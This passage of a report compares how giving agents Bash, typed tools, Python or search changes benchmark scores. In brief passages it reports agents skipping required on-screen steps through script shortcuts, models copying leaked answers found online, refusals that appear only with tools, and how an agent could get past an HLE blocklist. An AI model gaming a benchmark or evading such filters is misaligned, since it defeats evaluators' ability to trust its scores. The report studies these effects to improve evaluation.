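| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.3% | 2.7% | 20.2 | 7.0 |

Each result comes from a single run, and only the 13.2-point drop in Qwen 3.5 9B's rubric score is clearly too large to be chance. That model often mixed up the formats for the two tools, which made its actions invalid. It scored zero on 164 tasks. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B used Bash for only 0.8% of its actions, so those commands can hardly explain the changes in its scores.

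The OpenAI and Qwen agents with Bash also received a short hint in their prompts, which told them to use the shell for reading data and calculating, and to carry out the user's request visibly in the graphical interface. In a preliminary run without this hint, GPT-5.5's rubric score was about 24 points lower with Bash than with screen control alone. Agents without the hint tended to work out an answer in the shell and stop before doing the rest of the task. With the hint, GPT-5.5 scored 3.6 points higher with Bash than with screen control alone, so the hint changed the measured effect of Bash by nearly 28 points.

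### When a shortcut fails the task

According to Jang and colleagues, Bash is fast and reliable for reading data from the applications. This helps with questions such as how much Michael usually tips for food delivery, where the agent has to go through many past orders.

Bash became a problem when the task also required actions on the screen. In a failure that the researchers call a UI shortcut, the agent gets its data through a script or command and finishes without doing what the criteria mention, such as opening the application, moving a card or saving a file. In one task involving SprintBoard, a project-management application, a Claude agent made 55 rounds of requests with `curl`, a command that fetches data from web addresses. The judge objected that "it never actually opens the three SprintBoard projects".

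Some of these cases are real failures, such as when the user wants a card moved and the agent only reads it. But if the user only wants information, an agent that finds it without opening the project has done the job.

This pattern appeared only in the two Claude models, although the OpenAI models used Bash more. Bash made up 52% of GPT-5.5's actions and 24% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The OpenAI models more often failed by declaring a task finished too early. The Claude agents were also the only ones that hadn't received the hint about working visibly, which may partly explain their shortcuts.

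Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on 69.0% of the tasks where it didn't use Bash and 52.9% of the tasks where it did. It used Bash more often on harder tasks that involved several applications, so the difference doesn't show that Bash lowered its score. The 69.0% also comes from only 29 tasks.

### Agents that have to learn to use a shell

*HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on OSWorld, where Qwen 3.5 9B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 18.4% when a shell was added. Four other agents lost 2.5 to 11.5 points. One of them, EvoCUA-32B, used the shell in only 0.15% of its steps, so the shell commands it ran can't be the main reason for its loss. The new instructions or action format could have lowered its score, or the drop could be due to chance.

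The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen 3.5 9B, one with a shell and one without, on similar examples and the same practice tasks. The version with a shell solved 53.6% of the tasks in an average of 14.0 steps, compared with 50.4% in 22.1 steps for the version without. The difference in success rate could be due to chance, but the reduction in steps is substantial. The trained agent also adapted its approach to the task, using the shell for 84% of its steps in operating system tasks but only about a quarter in Chrome tasks.

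How the harness presents the shell also affects performance. In another test, Chen and colleagues trained the model on the same examples in two formats. It solved 38.8% of the tasks when screen control and the shell were separate tools, and 46.0% when it sent both kinds of action through a single Bash tool.

### Using an interface or getting the job done

If the agent has Bash and the grader checks only the result, as in OSWorld, the score measures whether the agent can complete tasks on a computer. This includes choosing well between Bash and the screen, and bad choices are one reason adding Bash can lower an agent's score. A model could also raise its score by writing better scripts without improving at screen actions such as dragging a slider.

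Without a Bash tool, the score comes closer to measuring use of the graphical interface, but the agent can still type commands in a terminal window. An experimenter who wants to test clicking and typing in ordinary applications has to block the terminal, choose tasks that have no command-line solution, or at least check the logs to see how many successes depended on typed commands.

When the grading criteria require visible steps, as in MyPCBench, the score also measures whether the agent works the way the graders expect. This requirement makes sense if the user needs a change in the application or has asked to follow the work on the screen. If the instructions don't mention the requirement, an agent can lose credit for not meeting it.

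## Bash alone or a set of dedicated tools for coding agents

Almost every coding agent has Bash, because it needs to run programs and tests. Its designer has to decide whether to add other tools. To correct one line of a file with Bash alone, the agent can write a short Python script or a `sed` command, which replaces text that matches a pattern. With an editing tool, it gives the file's name, the old text and the new text, and the harness makes the change. Agents with dedicated tools usually keep Bash, so the action space is open either way and the agent can do much the same things. But the tools affect how many steps it needs and which mistakes it is likely to make.

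Quotation marks often cause errors in a shell. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes a phone task in which OpenAI's agent Codex had to save a note containing an apostrophe, which Bash also uses to mark the start and end of text. With Bash alone, the agent took ten steps to recover from the error this caused. With a tool for writing files, it saved the note in one step. In another task, similar errors kept the Bash-only agent from reading a database's structure. It then failed the task because it left fields without a value where the grader expected empty text. The researchers chose these cases to explain their results, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

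Bash, however, lets an agent search for a function, change it and run the tests in one command, while dedicated tools usually require a separate step for each.

### From SWE-agent to the Bash-only leaderboard

*SWE-agent* (2024) argued for dedicated tools. Its interface, designed for working on code, raised the score on SWE-bench by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell, according to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026). SWE-agent scored 12.47% in March 2024, according to the SWE-bench news page. In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python with Bash as its only tool, scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. This shows that a model no longer needed a special interface to do well. It doesn't show that Bash alone is better, because the two scores come from different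 sets of tasks and are more than a year apart.

SWE-bench's maintainers then used mini-SWE-agent for a Bash-only leaderboard. The top entries on the original leaderboard used very different harnesses, and some made several attempts at each task and reviewed them. The maintainers had mainly wanted to evaluate language models, so they ran every model in the same simple harness to get an "apples-to-apples" comparison. The Bash-only leaderboard is now the default view for SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI, which also publishes model evaluations, chose a Bash-only harness for the same reason.

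Even a harness with one tool can change between versions. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent reads the command from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for calling tools. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

For its own runs, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI instead gives models Bash, a text editor like Anthropic's and a patch tool like OpenAI's. It chose these tools because they belong to the two leading programming interfaces for coding models, other developers often adopt them, and they have changed little over several generations of models. This setup is probably closer to how people use Claude and GPT models, but it may favour those models over ones trained on other tools.

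### Full tools and Bash alone in the same harness

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the dedicated tools from a harness they had built for ablation experiments. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). The models attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which take place entirely on the command line.

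The full set had eight tools: three for reading, writing and editing files; three for listing, finding and searching them; one for fetching web pages; and Bash. The "Bash only" condition kept only Bash from these eight, but both conditions also had a tool for updating a plan and one for recalling earlier output.

| Benchmark | Model | Full tools | Bash only | Difference in points | Significant | Cost per task, full tools | Cost per task, Bash only |
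|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0 | Yes | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 | No | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6 | Yes | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2 | Yes | $3.14 | $1.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | −10.1 | Yes | $0.14 | $0.02 |
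| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | −4.5 | No | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | +5.6 | No | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 37.1% | 43.8% | +6.7 | No | $2.22 | $2.75 |

Each model attempted each task once per condition. Fan and colleagues tested the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that the agent solved in one condition and failed in the other. If the tools made no difference, these tasks should split about evenly between the two conditions. They also corrected for multiple comparisons.

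The gains on Terminal-Bench are only five tasks for Nemotron 550B and six for Mistral, so they could be due to chance. On SWE-bench without the tools, Nemotron 550B solved 18 more tasks at less than half the cost, while Mistral solved 116 fewer and fell from first place to second.

Fan and colleagues conclude that dedicated tools help models that are weak at Bash and add overhead for models that are good at it. A model can be weak at Bash but strong in general. With the full tools, Mistral did slightly better on SWE-bench than the 550B model, yet it lost the most of any model without them. A designer therefore can't tell from a model's overall score whether it needs the tools.

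They also say that Bash alone saves capable models money, especially on command-line tasks. Their own figures don't show greater savings on those tasks. The 550B model saved about 52% on SWE-bench but about 30% on Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, where Mistral's cost rose by 24%. The 30B model's low Bash-only costs aren't a real saving, because many of its runs ended early.

### Why the models reacted differently

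The smallest model kept calling tools that were no longer available. Fan and colleagues explain that it fell back on the kinds of tool call it had learned in training instead of using Bash for the same operations. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its Bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15. Its 3.4% score may therefore understate how well it can write shell commands. A harness that converted these calls into Bash might recover some of the loss, but Fan and colleagues didn't try this.

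The 30B model's success rate on SWE-bench also fell, from 25.2% to 13.6%, when the researchers restored the file tools but removed the planning tool and its instructions. This drop was almost as large as the one without the file tools. Removing planning changed the three larger models' success rates by no more than 2.6 points.

Nemotron 550B did more with each command when it had only Bash. It made 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench than it did with the dedicated tools. Its largest edit in a typical SWE-bench task grew from 18 lines to 54, and it re-edited files 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. The editing tool seems to have led it to make a small change, look at the result and change the file again.

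Mistral's results depended on the kind of task. When it had all the tools, it used Bash for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40.4% on SWE-bench, so removing the other tools took away much more of its usual actions on SWE-bench. With Bash alone, 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. The difference is 158 runs, more than enough to account for the 116 tasks it lost.

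### Checks that come with the tools

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more tools, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Their editing tool rejects edits to a file that the agent hasn't read. After an edit to a Python file, the harness also checks the code and reports problems such as syntax errors and undefined names. Edits made through Bash don't trigger either check, though the agent can run its own. The system prompts also differ.

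Some of the benefit of the full tools may therefore come from the checks. An experimenter could test this by running the same checks whenever a file changes, whichever tool the agent used. The comparison is still useful to a designer choosing between two complete interfaces, because the checks are a good reason to have an editing tool.

### Similar scores, different reliability

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to keep the agents' capabilities the same and change only how the tools presented them. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 65 bugs from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark designed to limit contamination. Each model attempted each bug ten times under each of six conditions, making 11,700 runs. In one condition, the agents had only Bash. Another added four simple tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files,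 which short shell commands can also do.

The average success rates were similar across conditions, but the simple tools made success more reliable. Xu and colleagues measured this with pass^k, the estimated probability that an agent would solve the same task k times in a row:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

n is the number of attempts, c is the number of successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts has a success rate of 90%, but its pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%, because half of the possible groups of five attempts include the failed attempt.

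With the simple tools, pass^9 rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen, from 26.6% to 28.0% for Kimi and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude. Qwen's gain persisted when the researchers increased the number of attempts to 30. Kimi's also stayed about the same size, but 1.4 points is only about one of the 65 tasks, so the gain might not appear with a different selection of bugs.

Qwen probably improved because it made fewer mistakes when operating the computer. With Bash alone, it averaged 3.11 such errors per run. With the simple tools, edits that broke the program fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Errors such as naming a file that didn't exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, possibly because the tools reported mistakes that a shell command would not have reported. Kimi and Claude made few errors to begin with, so the tools had fewer to prevent.

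The tools also increased the number of input tokens by 20% for each of these two models. Both already combined more operations in each Bash command than Qwen did, and the tools split this work into separate steps. For Qwen, the number of input tokens fell by 32%.

Xu and colleagues also replaced Bash with a tool that ran Python code. Success rates were again similar, and the agents needed 28% to 40% fewer steps. In the WebChoreArena trial, by contrast, Python actions cut GPT-5's score by more than half. The difference is probably due to the tasks, because code files are easier to handle in Python than web pages are.

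Other additions had less effect. A tool for searching the code with plain-English questions led agents to read more of the relevant files, but also more irrelevant ones, and they didn't clearly solve more bugs. A scratchpad for writing down thoughts changed little, since the models mostly repeated what they would have written anyway.

### Claude Code and Codex with fewer tools

Yang, Yu and Desell tested two products that programmers use, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. In each condition, the agents made three attempts at each of 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computing tasks, such as processing data or solving numerical problems.

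| Condition | Tools |
|---|---|
| `baseline` | The product's usual tools, including Bash and file editing |
| `bash_only` | Bash and tools for reading and searching files, but not for editing them |
| `code_only` | One tool that runs Python and Bash and remembers variables between calls |

The names are misleading because the `bash_only` agent still had dedicated tools for reading and searching. The `code_only` agent came closer to having Bash alone, although it also had Python directly available. The next table compares `code_only` with the cheaper of the other two conditions.

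| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate, points | Change in cost | Cost change significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% | Yes |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% | No |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% | No |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% | Yes |

None of the differences in pass rate is significant. All nine attempts ended the same way in 74% to 95% of tasks, depending on the agent and the type of task. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that the tools affect how the agent works and what this costs, but not whether it succeeds. Their conclusion fits the two products they tested but not every model, since Mistral lost 23 points in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

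Claude Code probably cost more on SWE-bench for two reasons. It had to write a script for every file change, and it produced 40% more output tokens. It also spent more on failed attempts. On the tasks it solved in all three conditions, the cost difference shrank from 14.4% to 4.1%. Codex saved money because its scripts returned less text for the model to read. Its longest results reached about 40,000 characters with its usual tools and less than half that with scripts.

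The Codex results depend on the agent having followed instructions. Claude Code lets an experimenter switch tools off, but Codex has no such setting for its patch tool, so the researchers asked Codex in the prompt not to use it. In 110 log files from Codex's SWE-bench runs, they counted 344 uses of the patch tool in the baseline, seven in `bash_only` and four in `code_only`. The restriction worked well here, but an experimenter would have to repeat this check for any other model.

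An agent with a shell can also look for the answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects whose developers have already fixed the bug, and the fix may be in the project's version history. Yang, Yu and Desell deleted this history before each run. Epoch AI removes everything saved after the bug report and blocks internet access. Without such precautions, a score with Bash could partly measure how well the agent finds the published fix.

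### The same operations as typed tools or commands

In most comparisons, the shell can do things that the dedicated tools can't, or the two have different documentation. *MCP vs. CLI*, a Scale Labs experiment (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), removed these differences. Two simulated businesses had 113 and 140 tools, and the researchers generated a command-line version of each tool from its description. An agent could either call a typed tool through MCP or run a command that did the same thing. The 50 tasks usually took 50 to 100 tool calls each, and the researchers ran every task at least four times per condition.

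For Claude Opus 4.6, the better interface depended on the business. In the business with more than 30,000 records, where the agent had to search widely, the success rate was 8.5% with typed tools and 17.7% with commands. In the smaller business, where the tasks required precise lookups and updates, it was 11.8% with typed tools and 7.3% with commands.

The newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had similar success rates with either interface. Hou and colleagues think this is because they make fewer mistakes when using tools. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern when the researchers turned its reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the error rate from badly constructed queries was 36% with typed tools and 23% with commands. With reasoning on, the rates fell to 16% and 10%, so there were fewer errors for the commands to prevent.

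The costs still differed.

| Model | Interface | Turns per run | Median time | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Typed tools | 16.0 | 423 s | $2.84 | $18.90 |
| Opus 4.8 | Commands | 42.2 | 597 s | $3.52 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Typed tools | 22.0 | 223 s | $3.51 | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Commands | 45.2 | 267 s | $2.11 | $12.80 |

Dividing the cost per run by the cost per solved task gives success rates of only about 14% to 16%. The tasks were hard for both models, so an easier set might show differences that did not appear here.

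Both models took more turns with commands than with typed tools, partly because the agent had to look up how each command worked, while the typed tools were already described in its prompt. But commands cost more only with Opus 4.8. Hou and colleagues attribute this difference to the harnesses. Opus ran in Claude Code, which saves long results from typed tools to files. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which resends those results to the model with each later call, making typed tools expensive. The cost figures therefore don't show which interface is generally cheaper for either model.

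When the researchers offered both commands and typed tools, the models almost always used the typed tools. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did significantly worse this way than when the researchers assigned broad searches to commands and precise reads and changes to typed tools, so adding a tool may not help unless the agent uses it for the right tasks.

### When the shell can do more

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two newer models and found a large difference between interfaces. It used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company with coworkers and internal websites, and 480 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The scores include partial credit.

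| Benchmark | Model | Typed tools | Programs that call typed tools | Bash | Bash and typed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 67.2% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 45.5% |

Bash gave these agents abilities that the typed tools didn't. With typed tools alone, they couldn't run their own code, a serious handicap in a software company. Mak and colleagues also had to write the 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany, since the benchmark doesn't provide any. A low score can therefore partly reflect what they left out, as with Bechard and colleagues' function lists.

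In the condition shown in the second column of scores, the agent could write programs with loops and conditions, but the programs could act only through the typed tools. If Bash helped mainly by letting agents combine many operations, these programs should have helped too. They raised the score by eight points for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany and not at all in the other three cases. Most of the benefit of Bash therefore seems to come from actions the typed tools don't allow, which would also explain why Hou and colleagues found so little difference when both interfaces offered the same operations. However, only 65% of the calls to run such programs on TheAgentCompany succeeded, compared with 92% of Bash calls, so a better system for running the programs might have raised the scores.

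Adding the typed tools to Bash brought no detectable improvement and more than doubled the tokens Opus 4.8 used on TheAgentCompany. Mak and colleagues recommend Bash alone for companies that can isolate the agent from anything it might damage. Where security rules require a fixed list of approved actions, they recommend programs that call typed tools, which used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time.

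## Allowing Python and web search on question-answering tests

In a question-answering test, a model reads a question and writes an answer, which a grader compares with a reference answer. Many of these tests were designed for models without tools, so they measure what a model remembers and how well it reasons. With a Python interpreter, the model can calculate some answers instead of reasoning them out, and with a search engine, it can look up facts it doesn't remember. A correct answer then no longer shows the same ability. Some test designers therefore restrict tools. ARC Prize, for example, bans code execution by default in ARC-AGI-3.

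### Mathematics contests with Python

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, shows how much Python can change a test. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and contestants may not use calculators. If a problem asked how many three-digit numbers are divisible by the sum of their digits, a contestant would have to find a pattern that makes the counting manageable, while a model with Python could check all 900 numbers in a short loop.

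When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that Python raised o3's score on that year's AIME from 88.9% to 98.4% and o4-mini's from 92.7% to 99.5%. OpenAI cautioned against comparing the scores with Python to those of models without tools.

A year later, AIME was too easy to be informative even without Python. Anthropic called it saturated in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the new model. Anthropic instead used the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs, and Mythos Preview scored 97.6% without tools. Python helps less with proofs, because finding a number with a loop doesn't show why it is right.

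Tools also made little difference on ArxivMath, a set of 49 problems taken from recent research papers. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the model scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them. It attempted each problem four times in each condition, so the difference is one correct attempt out of 196.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, some with images, on dozens of subjects. The questions are meant to be difficult even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick internet search. Search can still help a model that reads many pages.

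| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |

The first three rows come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises the results for Mythos Preview and its competitors. The others come from Anthropic's two system cards.

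Mythos Preview's gain of 7.9 points equals about 200 questions. This is a net figure, since a model can also find a misleading page and abandon a correct answer.

Tools changed the order of the first three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the other two by more than four points without tools but scored lowest of the three with tools. This may be partly because the developers gave their models different search tools. If so, the second column compares search tools as well as models.

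Newer scores are higher, but they only cover models with tools. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. It also lists 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 gained 8.6 points on its predecessor, about as much as Opus 5 gained from having tools. Without a score for the unaided model, a reader can't tell whether Fable 5.2's gain came from more knowledge or better searching.

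### What "with tools" meant

The phrase "with tools" covered six settings for Mythos Preview, and two of them were different for Opus 5.

| Setting | What it does | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Finds pages | Yes | Yes |
| Web fetch | Retrieves the contents of a page | Yes | Yes |
| Code execution | Runs programs that the model writes | Yes | Yes |
| Programmatic tool calling | Lets those programs call other tools | Yes | Yes |
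| Context compaction | Replaces earlier material with a shorter version | Every 50,000 tokens | No |
| Token limit | Ends the attempt | 3 million | 1 million |

With programmatic tool calling, the model can write a program that runs twenty searches and returns only the lines containing a certain name. Without it, the model has to make each search separately and read all the results.

Context compaction is part of the harness. It lets the model keep working after its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, would have been full, but it gives the model no new source of information. Mythos Preview could go through 50,000 tokens about 60 times before reaching its limit.

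The two models' identical scores of 64.7% therefore come from different tool conditions. Opus 5 might have scored higher with three million tokens. Compaction may also have removed some details Mythos Preview needed later.

The amount of work a model does can affect its score as much as its tools do. All Things How, a technology website, gives HLE scores for Claude Opus 4.7 at five levels of reasoning effort. They rise from 43.0% at the lowest level to 55.4% at the second highest, then fall to 54.7% at the highest. The 12.4-point spread is larger than the gain that Mythos Preview or Opus 5 got from tools. If a model uses more tokens when it has tools, some of its gain may come from the extra tokens.

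Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that benchmarks models, got 53% for Opus 5, lower than either of Anthropic's figures. A model's score on a given benchmark also depends on who ran the test and how.

### The four-cell design

Python can't take the credit for the gain on HLE, because Anthropic added Python and search together. Separating them takes four runs of the same model, with neither tool, with Python only, with search only and with both. Anthropic's system cards give the first and last of these for Mythos Preview:

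| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 56.8% | unknown |
| With Python | unknown | 64.7% |

The missing cells matter because very different effects would produce the same two published scores. The invented figures below show three of the possibilities.

| Invented case | Python only | Search only | Gain from Python without search | Gain from Python with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
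| Search does nearly all the work | 57.3% | 64.0% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Python does nearly all the work | 63.8% | 58.0% | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| The tools help only together | 57.0% | 57.5% | 0.2 | 7.2 |

In the third case, "the effect of Python" has no single value, because it depends on whether the model can also search. The interaction between the two tools is

I = (both − search only) − (Python only − neither),

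where each term is a success rate. I is 0.2 points in the first case, −0.3 in the second and 7.0 in the third. (Elsewhere, an interaction effect compares models. Here it compares conditions for one model, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The third case is plausible for some questions. For example, a question might ask how many of the 240 stars in a nineteenth-century catalogue are within five degrees of another star in it. With Python alone, the model lacks the stars' positions unless it has memorised the catalogue. With search alone, it can find the positions but has to compare 28,680 pairs of stars in its own text. With both, it can load the catalogue and compare the pairs in a few lines of code.

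Programmatic tool calling complicates the design because it needs both code and another tool for the code to call. If an experimenter allows it in the "both" cell, the agent there has an ability it lacks in the other three cells. A fifth run, in which the agent has Python and search but Python can't call search, would show how much this ability adds.

All the runs should also have the same token limit, reasoning effort and compaction rules, and the experimenter should record how many tokens the model used. Each cell needs several attempts per question. If the results of two single runs differ on a fifth of the 2,500 questions, chance alone can shift the difference between their scores by almost two points either way. The interaction is even less certain because it combines four scores, so a single set of runs could easily fail to detect an interaction of one or two points.

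### Python without search

Anthropic has tested a model on questions about images with Python but without search. The model got a sandbox with image analysis software, along with a tool for cropping images.

| Test | Content | Model | Without tools | With Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning | Charts from research papers | Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| FigQA | Figures from biology papers | Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% |
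| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding a button or menu in a screenshot | Mythos Preview | 79.5% | 92.8% |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Chartography | 100 specialised types of chart | Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

The model can use these tools to enlarge a small part of a chart or measure the position of a line in pixels. On Chartography, where answers must fall within a range set by experts, the tools raised Opus 5's score by 53.4 points. The model got both tools at once, so the gain can't be credited to Python alone, but it can't have come from web search.

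Python may help with HLE's image questions in the same way, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from these five tests, where it ranges from two points to more than fifty.

The effect of enabling tools also depends on the model. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools, less than four months after Opus 5 scored 29.6%. A model that reads charts well unaided has much less to gain from measuring them with Python, so estimates of how much tools help on a benchmark can become outdated along with its scores.

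Tool use can also affect grading. Anthropic found that the older Claude model it used to grade FigQA and CharXiv sometimes produced badly formatted verdicts, especially after long records of tool use, which lowered scores for reasons unrelated to the answers. Anthropic switched to a newer grader and retested earlier models with the expanded tools. With the old grader, the measured gain from tools would have been too small.

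### Answer leakage through search

Web search can let a model find a test's answers online, which it can't do with Python in a sealed sandbox. HLE's questions and answers are on the internet, so a model can search for the wording of a question, open a copy of the dataset and get credit for reporting the answer it finds there, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

Contamination can raise a model's score both with and without tools, but leakage through search raises only the score with tools, which makes tools look more useful than they are.

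Anthropic took two precautions with Mythos Preview. First, it blocked websites known to discuss HLE in both the search tool and the fetch tool. The blocklist works by comparing text. The software converts each address to lower case, removes the slashes and blocks it if it contains any pattern on the list. The patterns cover:

- whole websites that host the questions, including Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets
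- homework-help sites
- individual research papers, blog posts, social-media posts and a forum thread
- any address that contains "last-exam" or "hle-exam"

Such a list can only block pages that someone has thought of. A new copy of the questions at an unremarkable address would get through. An agent could also bypass a filter on the search and fetch tools if its Python had direct internet access.

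The list can also block too much. The pattern for Hugging Face's short address ends in ".co", so it also matches some unrelated addresses that end in ".com". The blocked homework sites contain course notes that could be legitimate sources for a difficult question. Overblocking makes search look less useful than it would be to an ordinary user.

As a second precaution, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every transcript and flagged those in which the tested model seemed to have taken an answer from a source about HLE. Anthropic regraded the confirmed cases as incorrect. It followed the same procedure for Opus 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reviewer.

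Such a review can miss cases of leakage, though one correction suggests that catching more of them may not change the score much. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more cases. The new detector may have missed some too, so the small correction doesn't prove that little leakage remains.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as leakage. A model that finds a research paper containing the answer has used search as intended, but finding a blog post that discusses the exam question is cheating. A page that repeats the question and answer without naming HLE is harder to classify, and a reviewer looking for sources about HLE could easily overlook it.

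Regrading can make the score too low, because a model that finds a leaked answer gets no credit even if it would have solved the question anyway. Anthropic could estimate this effect by rerunning the flagged questions with the leaking pages blocked.

Questions that have never been online would give a cleaner test of leakage. If the model gained eight points from tools on the public questions and only five on equally difficult private ones, leakage would be a likely reason for the difference.

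Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with tools on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. To check for contamination, Anthropic ran the model without tools or its usual reasoning step, and it still scored 24.0%. In some of the longer responses, the model reasoned its way to the answer from what it knew, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% score among responses of at most 5,000 tokens a better upper limit on memorisation. This check covers answers that the model remembered from training, but it can't detect answers copied from a leaked page during the test.

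### The same biology with and without code

Using code is optional in HLE's tool condition, but some scientific benchmarks require it, so a model with the necessary scientific knowledge can fail because its program doesn't work. *Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026), an ICML paper, introduces DISSECT to separate coding failures from gaps in scientific knowledge. DISSECT's nine biosecurity tasks include matched pairs that test the same scientific content, with only one version requiring code.

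Models that scored close to the maximum without code could fall almost to the minimum when they had to run code, and the ranking of the models could change. A low score on the version with code therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. A better tool or more practice with programming might be enough to raise the score. This matters when a government or developer uses the score to judge what a model could help someone do.

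The researchers call their evidence preliminary. It comes from only two matched pairs, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is in biology benchmarks. The result doesn't contradict the gains on HLE, because DISSECT compares a task that needs code with one that doesn't, while Anthropic gave the model tools for questions it could also try to answer without them. Still, the researchers found that code tools could be counterproductive on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning.

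They also found that a model might refuse a task when it had a tool interface but answer it without one. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make this look like a difference in knowledge. An experimenter can avoid this by reporting refusals separately for each tool condition.

Refusals can even change which model is being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators encountered safeguards on Claude Fable 5. When they used Anthropic's API, a flagged prompt led to a refusal, which they could count as a failure or retry with Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. An evaluator who compared Fable 5 without tools through the API and with tools in Claude Code could therefore have credited Fable 5 with some of Opus 4.8's answers.

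## ARC-AGI-3: fixed game moves, no code tool and two official harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions. Every agent has the same few moves, and the official tests provide no Python, shell or search engine. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another, on the same games and at the same reasoning effort, because the harnesses differed in what they let the model remember.

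### The games and their moves

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has to work out the rules and the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. In tu93, the player has to get through a maze while disarming turrets. In g50t, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan each run so that the ghosts hold switches open.

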